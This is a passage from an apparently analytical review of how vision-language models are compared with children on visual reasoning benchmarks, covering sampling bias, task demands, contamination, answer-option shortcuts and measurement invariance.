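The commercial models tested were already behind the leading ones when the benchmark came out in June 2026. OpenAI, for example, had released GPT-5.5 in April. Results from related tests suggest that this gap matters. *MultiView-Bench* (2026) measures how well models combine several views of the same scene. On one task with a 90-degree rotation, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 61% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 78%. On the same task with a 23-degree rotation, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 23% and Claude Opus 4.8 64%.

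Combining views and telling a turned shape from its mirror image are different skills, so a model could improve at one without improving at the other. *Spatial-IQ* (2026) includes tasks labeled "mental rotation". For 90-degree turns, scores ranged from 3.5% for a GLM model to 40.1% for a Claude model. The GLM model's low score suggests that guessing rarely works on this test, so the Claude model probably had some ability to rotate what it saw, though it still got most of the items wrong.

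The people who took *Spatial-IQ* tended to get the 90-degree and 180-degree versions of a scene either both right or both wrong, with a correlation of 0.39. For the leading models, the correlation was about 0.2. Success on one rotation therefore predicted success on the other less well for models than for people.

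## Matching the test takers and the test

When a model scores 20 points below a group of children, part of the gap may come from which children took the test or how the researchers ran it. The main comparisons differ widely in both. Dashes mark missing details.

| Test | Source of the child figure | Recruitment | Items shared with models | Practice | Children's time | Help and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
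| SMART-101 | Exam records of 2020 and 2021, ages about 6–8 | Entered a competition | Children had the originals, networks had variants | Up to 1,600 variants per puzzle for networks | 75 minutes for 24 questions | Mostly exam conditions |
| SMART-840 | Exam records, nearly 30,000 children a year in grades 1–12 | Entered a competition | All 840 | – | 75 minutes per exam | Exam conditions |
| M3Kang | Exam records, over 68,000 children aged 10–18 | Entered a competition | The 2024 exams | – | – | Exam conditions |
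| KiVA | 42 children aged 3–5 | Early childhood centres, online platform | Ten per child, out of 1,400 | One item with feedback for children | – | – |
| Museum grid puzzles | Visitors from age 3, in groups of 144 and 88 that included adults | Visited a museum | All 16, as digits for models | Two examples for visitors, one for models | – | Some parents helped |
| ChildBench | Two children aged 5 | – | 100 for children, more for models | One worked example for some models | – | Parents present |
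| BabyVision | 80 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 | One school population | 20 of 388 | – | 45 minutes | Code for some later models |
| KidVis | Three children aged 6–7 | – | Apparently all 500 | – | – | – |
| LEVANTE-bench | 1,547 children aged 5–12 | Schools, a laboratory, homes | Six tasks, with a selection of items per child | – | About an hour for all nine LEVANTE tasks | Tablet or computer |

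Three of the four largest samples are children who entered a competition. The fourth, LEVANTE-bench, comes from a research project. Researchers who recruited children themselves usually tested fewer than 100.

### Why volunteers score higher

A sample is self-selected when the people in it, or their parents, decided whether they would take part. Imagine 1,000 second graders. On a puzzle exam, 100 of them would average 80%, another 400 would average 60%, and the remaining 500 would average 40%. The average for all of them is

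(100 × 80 + 400 × 60 + 500 × 40) ÷ 1,000 = 52%

Now suppose the exam is voluntary, and 40 children from the strongest group sign up, 40 from the middle group and 10 from the weakest. The entrants' average is

(40 × 80 + 40 × 60 + 10 × 40) ÷ 90 = 67%

A model that scores 60% is behind the average entrant, who scores 67%, but ahead of the average second grader. A bigger sample wouldn't change this, because 9,000 volunteers in the same proportions would have the same average.

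Researchers could correct for this if they knew how the entrants compare with other children. They could, for instance, give some entrants a short test with national norms, then weight each ability group by its share of the population. In the earlier example, that brings the average back to 52%. This works only if the weaker children who enter are like the weaker children who don't, but those who enter may be keener on puzzles.

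Entrants are probably stronger than their classmates, so a model that beats the average entrant would probably beat the average child too. If the model scores somewhat below the average entrant, we can't tell whether it would beat the average child.

### Schooling, language and effort

Second graders scored 9 points higher than first graders on the same Math Kangaroo exams, but they had also received another year of lessons, and a different mix of children may have entered from each grade. To separate age from schooling, researchers could compare children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a grade apart.

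Comparisons across countries also involve differences in language. Tan and colleagues also tested the models on German and Spanish versions of the LEVANTE tasks. The scores correlated fairly closely with those in English, but many models did worse on vocabulary and some did worse on mathematics. It would therefore be fairer to compare the Colombian children's scores with the models' Spanish scores than with their English ones. However, some models answered each German and Spanish item only once, instead of at least ten times, so these scores are noisier.

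Children may also try harder in some settings than in others. Yiu and colleagues told children and adults that their rewards depended on how well they did. Adults earned an extra cent per correct answer, and children earned stickers. A class that does puzzles for a visiting researcher may have less reason to concentrate. If bored children guess at random on one item in ten, an average that would have been 80% on four-option items drops to 74.5%.

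Researchers can exclude participants who weren't paying attention, but the rule shouldn't depend on the answers that count towards the score. Otherwise it also excludes people who tried hard but found the puzzles difficult. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested adults on questions about pictures, used eight separate attention checks, and kept only people who failed at most two. Similar checks could work with children if they are easy enough that a child who is paying attention always passes.

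### What corresponds to one child?

LEVANTE-bench includes data from 1,547 children and at least ten runs of each model. Ten runs of a model are more like one child taking the test ten times, with no memory of earlier attempts, than like ten test takers.

Suppose 100 children try two rotation puzzles, and 60 solve both while 40 solve neither. A model that has a 60% chance of solving each puzzle independently would, in 100 runs, solve both about 36 times, only one about 48 times, and neither about 16 times. Its accuracy on each puzzle matches the children's, but in about half of its runs it solves only one puzzle, which no child did.

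*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of this problem. Some people see the dress in a famous photograph as blue and black, and others see it as white and gold. Their combined answers look uncertain, although each person is quite sure. Ying and colleagues suggest that a model of a population should consist of many simulated individuals, each consistent across questions. Researchers could try prompting models to simulate children, but Shen and colleagues found that just telling a model to act a certain age didn't reliably work.

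Different models could also represent different children, as in the museum study, which averaged over 26 models. But those models were not a random sample from a population, and many models have similar designs and training data.

The most sensible way to rank a model among children is to treat it as one test taker and compare a typical run with each child's single exam. Repeated runs show how much the rank depends on chance. Cherian and colleagues report a standard deviation between runs of 7 points for GPT-4o on the Math Kangaroo exams for grades 1 and 2, and 10 points for Claude 3 Opus on the exams for grades 7 and 8. These figures are rough because the researchers ran some models only twice, but variation of that size could move a model past many children.

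### Task demands

A child who understands rotation can still fail a rotation item because the question is too long to remember. Psychologists use the term "task demands" for requirements, such as remembering the question, that are separate from the ability being tested. For example, turning the sums in an arithmetic test into stories mainly changes the task demands, while using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

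Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether task demands affect weaker models more, as they seem to with younger children. They presented the same items in a more demanding and a less demanding way to 13 open language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

In two of the four areas, number patterns and trick questions, the more demanding method required the model to write the answer. In the less demanding method, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to a fixed set of answers. A trick question might ask, for example, how much a coat costs if a chair and the coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The answer is $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first.

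The other two areas were predicting the last word of a passage and recognising grammatical sentences. In both, the more demanding test was to ask the model a question about the text, and the less demanding one was to measure the probability it gave to the text itself. A model may assign a higher probability to "Rachelle had bought that chair" than to "Rachelle had bought that chairs", but still choose wrongly when asked which sentence is more grammatical.

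Where Hu and Frank measured accuracy, they expressed the gap between the two methods in log odds. If p is the accuracy, the log odds are

ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Suppose a small model gets 60% right when it chooses an answer and 30% when it writes one, while a large model gets 90% and 80%. The gaps in log-odds are 1.25 and 0.81, so the small model loses more from having to write its answer.

The gap tended to shrink as models got larger. The effect was statistically significant in three of the four areas, but not for trick questions. The Pythia family of models mostly didn't follow the pattern. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, on number patterns and word prediction. In both areas, the less demanding method gave better results earlier in training.

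Guessing may explain part of the result for number patterns. A model that guesses will sometimes pick the right option but almost never write the right digits, so weak models would score higher when choosing than when writing, even if writing added no difficulty. Guessing can't explain the grammar result, because it gives 50% with either method. It can't explain the word prediction result either, because the researchers compared probabilities in that test instead of counting correct answers.

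Similarly, Tan and colleagues have since found in their prompt trials that elaborate instructions that helped larger VLMs often hurt smaller ones. But in a trial with five small models, requiring a structured format made little difference. Accuracy averaged 45.7% with the format and 46.9% when the models replied with a single letter.

A small model and a young child may both fail a puzzle for reasons unrelated to the ability it tests, and the reasons may differ. A three-year-old may forget a long question, while a model may get a picture at too low a resolution. Making the test easier for one may not help the other.

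### Format, time and repeated attempts

Kang and colleagues measured how much test conditions affect adults' performance. Their 153 participants answered a total of 960 questions about pictures from ten benchmarks. They saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or after seeing the picture.

In the main online experiment, people's accuracy was 66.9% when they saw the image for only 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they knew the question and could take their time. Of the 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 beat people in the first condition, but only six did in the second. Test conditions can therefore determine whether people or models score higher, although the 14-point difference isn't an estimate for the children in the comparisons here, who presumably had more than 80 milliseconds.

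The number of answer options also changes scores. The main experiment used two options per question, and Kang and colleagues repeated 192 of the questions with the original options, usually about four. Under the best conditions, people's accuracy dropped from 73.6% to 57.8%. To estimate how many questions they solved without guessing, we can use

(accuracy − chance level) ÷ (100% − chance level)

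After correcting for guessing, 73.6% accuracy with a chance level of 50% corresponds to 47% of puzzles solved, and 57.8% accuracy with a chance level of 25% corresponds to 44%. Most of the drop in accuracy was therefore due to fewer lucky guesses. The same correction can help when children and models had different numbers of options. It assumes that anyone who doesn't know the answer guesses evenly among all the options, which isn't true of a child who can rule out two of them.

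Time limits are harder to match. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski et al., 2020) points out that the time people have to look at a picture has no direct equivalent in many networks. For a VLM, the closest thing is a limit on how many tokens it can write. Nobody knows how many tokens correspond to the three minutes a second grader has for a Math Kangaroo problem.

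Repeated attempts can be an even bigger advantage, depending on how researchers count them. If a model has a 40% chance of solving an item, its average over three attempts is still 40%. But the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.4)³ = 78%

The model scores 35% if its answer to each puzzle is the one it gives at least twice in three attempts, and puzzles with no such answer count as wrong. Only the average is comparable with the score of children who had one attempt. To compare children with the other two figures, they would also need three attempts, and they might remember their earlier answers.

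### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 50% of new puzzles. If 30% of a test's puzzles are in its training data and it gets 95% of those right, its score is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 50%, or 63.5%.

Several of these tests are easy to obtain. Anyone can download the Math Kangaroo papers used in SMART-840 for a small fee, and the LEVANTE items are publicly available on GitHub. The LEVANTE licence forbids commercial use, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that some recent models may still have been trained on the items. Many children who enter Math Kangaroo probably practise on old papers too, but they haven't seen the exam they will take.

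Contamination usually raises a model's score, so it is unlikely to explain why the networks and VLMs of 2022 to 2024 did worse than children. It matters more for recent models that score higher than children.

Tan and colleagues don't consider contamination critical for their study because their main results aren't about absolute scores. But it could also affect their comparison of item difficulty. If a model has memorised some of the items that children find hard, it will find those items easy, which lowers the correlation between item difficulty for the model and for children. A low correlation could then be partly due to memorisation rather than a different way of solving puzzles.

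Ying and colleagues warn against using famous psychological tests on models for this reason. In the Sally-Anne test, a child has to say where a girl will look for something that was moved while she was away. Most children haven't read about this test, but the web pages used to train a model probably include descriptions of it. The researchers recommend using such tests as inspiration for new, richer tasks.

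New tasks need new child baselines, which take much longer to collect than a model's answers. A quicker check is to change the symbols in existing puzzles, as Beger and colleagues did with ARC, and have a small group of children try both versions to see whether the new one is harder.

### Identical or suitable conditions

Giving children and models the same picture, question and options rules out those things as the cause of a difference in their scores. But Funke and colleagues found a case where using the same pictures for people and machines was misleading.

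In a 2016 experiment that was later re-examined, people saw ever smaller or blurrier pieces of a photograph until most could no longer recognise the object. The last slight reduction lowered the share of people who recognised it by 71 percentage points on average. On the same pieces, the recognition rate of computer vision programs fell by only 14 points, and the original researchers concluded that people use visual features that the programs lacked.

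Funke and colleagues then had a network search for the smallest pieces it could recognise. When they reduced these slightly, the network's confidence in the right answer dropped by 99 points. Confidence isn't quite the same measure as a share of people, but the network clearly had a sharp limit too. The earlier experiment had missed it because it used the smallest pieces that people could recognise, not the smallest that the programs could.

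This supports testing children and models under the conditions that suit each. A three-year-old needs someone to read the question aloud, while a model can take it as text. Requiring both to read the question would treat them identically, but it would mainly test whether the child can read.

Researchers may bias the comparison by looking much harder for good conditions for one side. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% whichever prompt it gets, and researchers try 20 prompts on a 20-item test. If the results vary independently by chance, the best prompt will score about 70% on average, and the researchers would report a 20-point improvement that doesn't exist. They can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of items and measuring accuracy on another.

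A good compromise for comparing abilities is to keep the items, options and scoring the same but adapt the instructions and presentation. Where they can, researchers should also test each change on both children and models, as Yiu and colleagues did with KiVA's simpler wording. Identical conditions matter more for finding out who does better on an existing exam, because any help changes the result.

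### Guidance on human baselines

Researchers had published advice on these problems before most of the comparisons with children appeared. Funke and colleagues' checklist includes aligning the test conditions, reporting the differences that remain, and stating which tasks a conclusion applies to.

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, advise researchers to consider what people and algorithms can each do before designing the test, and to match the items given to each. Researchers should run the human part like a psychology study, with a pilot, a suitable sample from outside the research team, a random or balanced order of items, and a report of how much participants differed.

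*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, has similar requirements for human baselines. Reports should give the number of participants, their qualifications and recruitment, the conditions and resources they had, and any differences between their test and the model's. A report without a human baseline should explain why.

Most benchmark papers give much less information. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduce tests of visual question answering. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one paper mentioned a time limit for the people tested, and only one gave the screen resolution. Without such details, nobody can repeat the tests, even if they were done carefully.

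Missing details can make a human score hard to reproduce. On V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, the published human accuracy is about 99%. Kang and colleagues measured 60.6% under their best conditions, even with only two answer options. Their participants couldn't zoom in, and some targets may have been too small to see on the screen. For tests that depend on detail, Kang and colleagues therefore recommend letting people zoom in or stating that the screen limited their score.

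By these standards, the comparisons with children have different strengths:

- **KiVA** meets most of the requirements, including ethics approval, a practice item, clear exclusion rules and the same puzzles for children and models. Its main weakness is the small number of answers per child.
- **SMART-840** has an excellent match of items and a large number of children, but no measure of how entrants differ from their classmates.
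- **SMART-101** has less closely matched items, because the networks trained and took their tests on variants.
- **LEVANTE-bench** has well-documented tasks and open data on individual answers. It is weaker on matching language and picture quality.
- **BabyVision** gives the children's ages and the length of their test, but not who read them the questions, so other researchers couldn't repeat the test exactly.
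- **KidVis and ChildBench** have too few children to describe an age group, however carefully the researchers tested them.

In the museum study, the room was noisy and parents helped the children, but the researchers reported both problems, so readers can take them into account. Readers can't do that when a paper leaves out the testing conditions.

### Limits on testing children

Some of these weaknesses would be hard to avoid even with a larger budget. An ethics committee usually has to approve a study before it starts, as one did for KiVA. Parents generally have to give permission, and a child who wants to stop should be able to. A four-year-old may want to stop after ten questions, far fewer than the thousands a model can answer overnight.

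Because each child can answer only a few puzzles, covering a whole benchmark takes many children. KiVA has 1,400 puzzles, and each child answered ten, so getting one answer to every puzzle would take 140 children, and getting five would take 700. Yiu and colleagues collected 3 to 13 answers per puzzle from 250 adults, who could sit through much longer sessions.

Longer sessions with children would produce more answers, but tired children make more mistakes. If their accuracy falls from 80% in the first half of a session to 60% in the second, their 70% average partly measures stamina. Giving each child the items in a different order spreads the effect of tiredness across all the items, so none looks harder just because it always comes last, but the average remains lower than it would be if the children weren't tired.

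Another solution is to give each child a small, partly overlapping set of items. With 400 items, 20 per child and 50 answers per item, researchers need

400 × 50 ÷ 20 = 1,000 children

That is too many children for most AI laboratories to recruit for a single paper, but LEVANTE has shown that a shared project can test that many. Researchers who agree to its data-use terms can compare new models with the same children without testing anyone again. But the longer the items stay public, the more likely they are to be in those models' training data.

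## What a score can show about reasoning

Suppose researchers have matched the test takers and the test as well as they can, and a model still scores well below a group of children. Many people would conclude that the model lacks an ability the children have. Spelled out, this argument from failure is:

1. Children solve these puzzles by reasoning.
2. A system that could reason in the same way would solve them too.
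3. The model fails to solve them.
4. Therefore, the model can't reason in that way.

When a model does as well as the children, people may make an argument from success instead:

1. Children solve these puzzles by reasoning.
2. The model solves as many of them as the children do.
3. A system can only do that by reasoning as children do.
4. Therefore, the model reasons as children do.

Both arguments start from a claim about children that researchers haven't always checked. In the original KiVA puzzles, for example, a child could pick the right picture by matching the end state, without thinking about the change. Both arguments would be weak even if every child reasoned carefully, because a system that can reason may fail a puzzle because of something other than its reasoning, and a system may also solve a puzzle without the reasoning that children use.

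### Performance and competence

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what speakers know about their language, from performance, which is what they say. A native English speaker who slips and says "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should make the same distinction when a machine fails.

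Young children often know more than they can show. Infants drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when researchers show them one object resting on a surface and another floating in the air, they look longer at the floating one, apparently because it surprises them. Looking doesn't require good control of the hands, so this experiment can reveal an expectation that the infants' clumsiness hides.

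The way a machine is tested can also hide what it can do. Some image recognition networks, which have to choose from a fixed list of labels, confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars as a crossword puzzle. No person would do this unprompted, but when Firestone and a colleague gave people a similar choice of labels, such as "crossword puzzle", "bagel" or "school bus", people picked the network's label more often than chance. The networks' odd answers therefore came partly from the way they had to respond. Hu and Frank found a related effect in language models: extra task demands hid some of the smaller models' abilities.

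The distinction could easily become an excuse, since a defender of any failed model can suggest another hidden obstacle. Firestone proposes removing the likely obstacles and seeing whether the failure remains. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Nim's failure to learn grammar is much better evidence that chimpanzees can't learn language than their failure to speak.

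Firestone's example for machines is a puzzle in which the solver says whether two shapes are the same or different. Researchers trained nine convolutional networks, a common type of image recognition network, on simple visual puzzles, including this kind. The networks learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance on "same or different". People learned one of the same-or-different puzzles from six examples, while the best network was still not clearly above chance after a million. Firestone concludes that the difference is probably deep, because the pictures were simple and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from. The conclusion applies to networks of that design, which are much older and simpler than today's VLMs.

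The mental rotation results in LEVANTE-bench come fairly close to this standard, because the smaller models did not reliably score above chance with any prompt. In most of the other comparisons with children, researchers tried fewer ways of removing obstacles, so the results support the argument from failure less strongly.

### Seeing or reasoning?

A model that picks the wrong option in a matrix puzzle may have misread the pictures, or read them correctly but missed the pattern. Only the second mistake is a failure of reasoning in the narrow sense. In *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) tried to distinguish the two.

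VRIQ has 1,391 puzzles in five categories, including matrices, sequences and rotation. About half show geometric shapes and the rest show real-world objects and scenes. For 209 of the real-world puzzles, five models had to describe the puzzle as if to someone who couldn't see it, then reason and choose an answer. GPT-5.2 compared each description with a human-checked reference text that lists what is in the pictures without revealing the rule.

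These are the results for the three strongest models, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Descriptions judged correct | Right answers after a correct description | Right answers after a faulty description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 193 of 209 | 175 of 193 (91%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 179 of 209 | 163 of 179 (91%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 177 of 209 | 156 of 177 (88%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |

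All three models missed about 9 to 12% of the puzzles they had described correctly. They had evidently extracted the information in those pictures, so these mistakes look like failures of reasoning. LLaVA-1.6, an older open model, described only 25 of the puzzles correctly, so it probably had trouble extracting the information, well before it had to find the rule.

But the last column makes the results for the two newest models harder to interpret. GPT-4o nearly always failed after a faulty description, as we'd expect if it relied on what it had written. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did just as well after a faulty description as after a correct one, so their descriptions don't reliably show what information they used. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues point out that a model can use a detail it left out of its description, and may work on the answer before it writes any description. The judge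 may also have rejected some descriptions over details that didn't matter for the answer.

This uncertainty applies to the correct descriptions too. They show that a model could extract the right information, but not that it used this information to choose its answer. The judge also made mistakes. Human annotators disagreed with it on about 13 of Opus 5's descriptions, and only 16 of the model's wrong answers followed a description the judge had approved. Even a few wrongly approved descriptions would noticeably change the 9%.

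In a second experiment, the researchers gave three of the models the reference text along with the picture. LLaVA-1.6's accuracy on sequences rose by 42 percentage points, while GPT-4o gained only 2 to 6 points per category and still missed 10 to 17% of the puzzles. This is further evidence that GPT-4o's remaining mistakes aren't mainly due to misreading the pictures. LLaVA-1.6 may have improved partly because it had the puzzle as text, which many models handle better than images. The experiment didn't include Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

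The method works only for pictures that text can fully describe. The researchers had to leave out rotation and three-dimensional puzzles, and tangled lines like those in BabyVision would cause the same problem. So VRIQ can't separate seeing from reasoning on some of the puzzles where models have done worst compared with people.

The rotation scores in the full test show how the argument from failure can mislead, though. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 84.8% of the rotation puzzles with geometric shapes but only 35.1% of those with real-world objects. Researchers who had used only the real-world puzzles might have concluded that it couldn't rotate a picture in any useful sense. Claude Opus 5 scored about 75% on both kinds. The two sets don't contain matching puzzles, so we can't tell why Sol did worse on the real-world ones.

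VRIQ's human scores come from 20 adults and no children. The adults averaged 90% on the geometric puzzles and 98% on the real-world ones.

### Solving a matrix puzzle without the matrix

A high score most clearly fails to show reasoning when a system can find the answer without using the puzzle itself. This happened with RAVEN, a large set of computer-generated matrix puzzles from 2019 that researchers have used mainly to test networks trained on puzzles of the same kind. Each puzzle has eight answer options, so random guessing would score 12.5% on average. Researchers found that networks could score far above this when given only the options, with the matrix hidden during both training and testing.

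The program that generated RAVEN made each wrong option by changing one feature of the right answer. Suppose the right answer is a large black triangle and, to keep the example short, there are only four options:

- a large black triangle
- a small black triangle
- a large white triangle
- a large black square

Three of the four answer choices are large, three are black and three are triangles. A solver can find the right answer by combining the most common size, colour and shape, without knowing the pattern in the matrix.

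In a repaired version, I-RAVEN, the program starts with the right answer and makes a copy with one feature changed, such as a white triangle instead of a black one. It then copies both and changes a second feature in the copies, such as turning the triangles into squares. The four options are a black triangle, a white triangle, a black square and a white square, so each colour and each shape appears twice. After a third round there are eight options, and counting features no longer helps. The accuracy of networks given only these options fell to about chance.

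Networks that were given the matrix may have used it despite the shortcut, but a high score on the original RAVEN can't show that they did, and no one could detect the shortcut from the score alone. A child who solved a few dozen RAVEN puzzles without feedback would be unlikely to discover it, whereas training rewards a network for anything that leads to the right option.

Researchers can check any multiple-choice test for this kind of shortcut by hiding part of each puzzle. Cherian and colleagues did this by removing the pictures from SMART-101. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues reviewed their real-world puzzles for options that a solver could identify without applying the rule. A general VLM may not have been trained on puzzles from the test, which makes such a shortcut less likely but doesn't rule it out.

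### Equal totals from opposite strengths

A model can also match children's total without any flaw in the puzzles. Here is an invented test with two items.

| | Counting item | Sequence item | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Model | 30% | 90% | 60% |

The averages are equal, but the children are good at counting and the model is good at sequences. Which appears better depends on the mix of items. On a test with 15 counting items and five sequence items like these, the children would average 75% and the model 45%. With five counting items and 15 sequence items, the scores would be reversed.

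This test lacks measurement invariance, because it doesn't measure the same thing in both groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the formal definition. If X stands for the answers, ξ for the ability and g for the group, then for every level of ability

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

F gives the probability of each set of answers. So once we know a test-taker's ability, knowing their group shouldn't change what answers we expect. If the children and the model in the table had the same amount of a single ability, they should have had the same chance of solving each item.

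Psychologists look for test items that are unexpectedly hard for one group, a pattern they call differential item functioning. They compare how people of about the same overall ability in each group do on each item. A group that does worse on one item may just be weaker on the whole test. But if its members are 40 points behind on one puzzle and level with the other group on the rest, that puzzle probably requires something else, such as knowing a word that the group doesn't know.

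Tan and colleagues found signs of this in LEVANTE-bench. Relative to their overall mathematics scores, children did better than models on addition and on finding missing numbers. In the stories about other people's thoughts, children's accuracy varied between questions about reality, feelings and false beliefs, while the models did about equally well on all three. But the same types of sentence-understanding items tended to be hard for both. The researchers suggest that items may work differently for children and models, especially in reasoning. They didn't compare children and models of equal ability, so this isn't a full test of invariance.

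A full test would need results from many models or many runs of one model. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) treats more than 20 language models as a class of students, measures how many get each exam question right, and compares this with how hard the question is for real students. Researchers could do the same with picture puzzles.

Sühr and colleagues also give an example with real data from a personality test. People rate how well "inventive, finds clever ways to do things" describes them, an item meant to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading, which in this case is its correlation with the trait, was 0.60. Squaring the loading gives the share of the variation in answers that open-mindedness accounts for, which was 36%. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25 and the share was about 6%.

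The item therefore doesn't measure open-mindedness in GPT-4 as it does in people, even if both give it the same average rating. This calculation treats repeated runs of a model as a population, which the researchers admit is debatable. For picture puzzles, the equivalent check would be whether success on one rotation item correlates with success on others as strongly in models as in children.

### Why validating a test on children isn't enough

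A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that researchers establish validity using a representative sample of the people the test is for. For a children's matrix test, they might check that scores rise with age and that children who do well also do well on other reasoning tests. We can interpret a child's score because of what researchers have learned from testing many other children.

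None of that evidence is about models. A model's matrix score might also correlate with its scores on other puzzles, but perhaps only because larger models with more training do better on almost everything. Sühr and colleagues make this point about benchmarks in general. If scores on ten tests of "intelligence" rise together, all ten may be measuring the computing power used in training.

Researchers can check whether a test designed for people predicts how models behave in other tasks. According to Sühr and colleagues, tests of sexism, racism and morality failed this check, because their rankings of models didn't match the models' behaviour in related tasks. Matrix tests might do better, since their answers are objectively right or wrong, but researchers would need to test this.

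Even a test that works for one model may not work for another. Sühr and colleagues use the example of MMLU, a test for language models with 1,763 questions about law and 303 about chemistry. Extra training in law could raise a model's overall score a lot, but it would be strange to say its general intelligence had increased. Similarly, a network trained on 1,600 variants of each SMART-101 puzzle and a VLM not trained on any of them could get the same score for very different reasons.

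Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. This seems too strong if we only want to know whether models or children get more puzzles right, because that comparison doesn't require measurement invariance. They also accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. Their objection is strongest when someone uses a model's score to make a claim about its intelligence or reasoning age.

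### Do critics hold machines to a double standard?

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021) argues that many people who compare machines with humans judge the machines against an exaggerated picture of what humans can do. Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation" and applies the term to comparisons with animals too. In some older experiments, for example, children sat on a familiar adult's lap while chimpanzees faced a stranger behind a plastic screen. Researchers compared their scores without thinking much about how the lap might have helped.

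Buckner challenges the claim that networks need far more examples than people. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, so a baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it from different angles, and the brain may replay some of them during sleep. Buckner therefore thinks it would be fair to count tens of thousands of examples rather than one. Likewise, an adult who can copy an unfamiliar letter after seeing it once has had years of practice with other letters.

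People also take shortcuts. Buckner describes players of the video game *Fallout 4* who spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues because it earned them points. Nobody concludes that these players can't understand the game. With as much practice and feedback, people might also have exploited RAVEN's answer options, as networks did. Taking shortcuts therefore doesn't prove that networks don't really learn. But a high score still isn't evidence of reasoning if it comes from a shortcut, whether a network or a person earned it.

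People's explanations of their own choices are also unreliable. In "choice blindness" experiments, researchers secretly hand people an option they didn't pick, and most explain without hesitation why they chose it. It would therefore be unfair to expect a model's explanation to reflect perfectly how it found its answer. The comparison of stated rules on ConceptARC avoids part of this problem because the adults had to state their rules too.

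Testing children is one of the best protections against anthropofabulation. Without the exam records, many people would probably have overestimated how well first graders do on their own exam. The charge of a double standard applies more to tests that nobody has given to children, or tests in which a puzzle counts as solvable by humans because two adults solved it.

Buckner defends networks but explicitly leaves open whether they can combine what they know in new ways, apply it to very different tasks, or tell causes from correlations. Several of the visual puzzles test the first two. Buckner rejects some popular reasons for denying that networks think as people do, but doesn't try to prove that they do.

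### What developmental researchers want from the comparison

Many developmental psychologists compare models with children to learn how they reason, not to see which scores higher. Michael Frank, whom Mitchell quotes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, calls children "another kind of alien intelligence". Psychologists use children's mistakes as evidence of what they understand. For example, a four-year-old who is asked to apply a change to a new picture but copies the picture instead has understood something about the task but missed the change. LEVANTE-bench tries to get the same kind of information about models by comparing which wrong answers they and children choose.

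How a solver learned also affects what its score shows about reasoning. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) describe language and vision-language models as cultural technologies, which help people pass on what they know, and as efficient imitation engines. They compared models with children on designing new tools and discovering unfamiliar causal relationships, because imitating what people have written should help less with those tasks. A child who learns how a machine works by trying it might give the same answer as a model trained on text about the machine, but only the child has shown an ability to discover how something works.

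This reply is compatible with Buckner's criticism. We can stop assuming that people are perfect reasoners and still care about how the two kinds of learner differ. But to draw conclusions from the differences, we need to measure them.

### Differences in training

*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) puts children's early exposure to language at about 10 to 100 million words, and the training data of many current large language models at 1 to 10 trillion. The models therefore get between 10,000 and a million times as many words. The difference in visual experience is harder to measure because, as Buckner's case of the toy shows, it depends on what counts as one example.

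Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, looked at whether children also learn at a different pace. The study used parents' reports on the words that 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say. In the model that Frank fitted to these reports, the odds that a child says a particular word grow with age as follows:

odds = constant × age^κ

If κ is 1, children learn the same amount from each hour of hearing language at any age. If κ is higher, they learn more from each hour as they get older. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3.

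Suppose a child has a 50% chance of saying "spoon" at 20 months, or odds of 1. Two months later, the child is 1.1 times as old. If κ is 1, the odds rise to 1.1 and the chance to 52%. If κ is 10.6, the odds rise to 1.1^10.6, or about 2.7, and the chance to 73%.

Frank also trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ was around 1, so their learning didn't speed up. This suggests that the difference isn't simply due to models having the wrong kind of text. Children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and the words they already know help them work out new ones. The study doesn't show which of these matters most, because it compares how well different curves fit the data and doesn't change how the children learn. It is also about words, so we can't assume that children's learning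 speeds up in the same way on visual puzzles.

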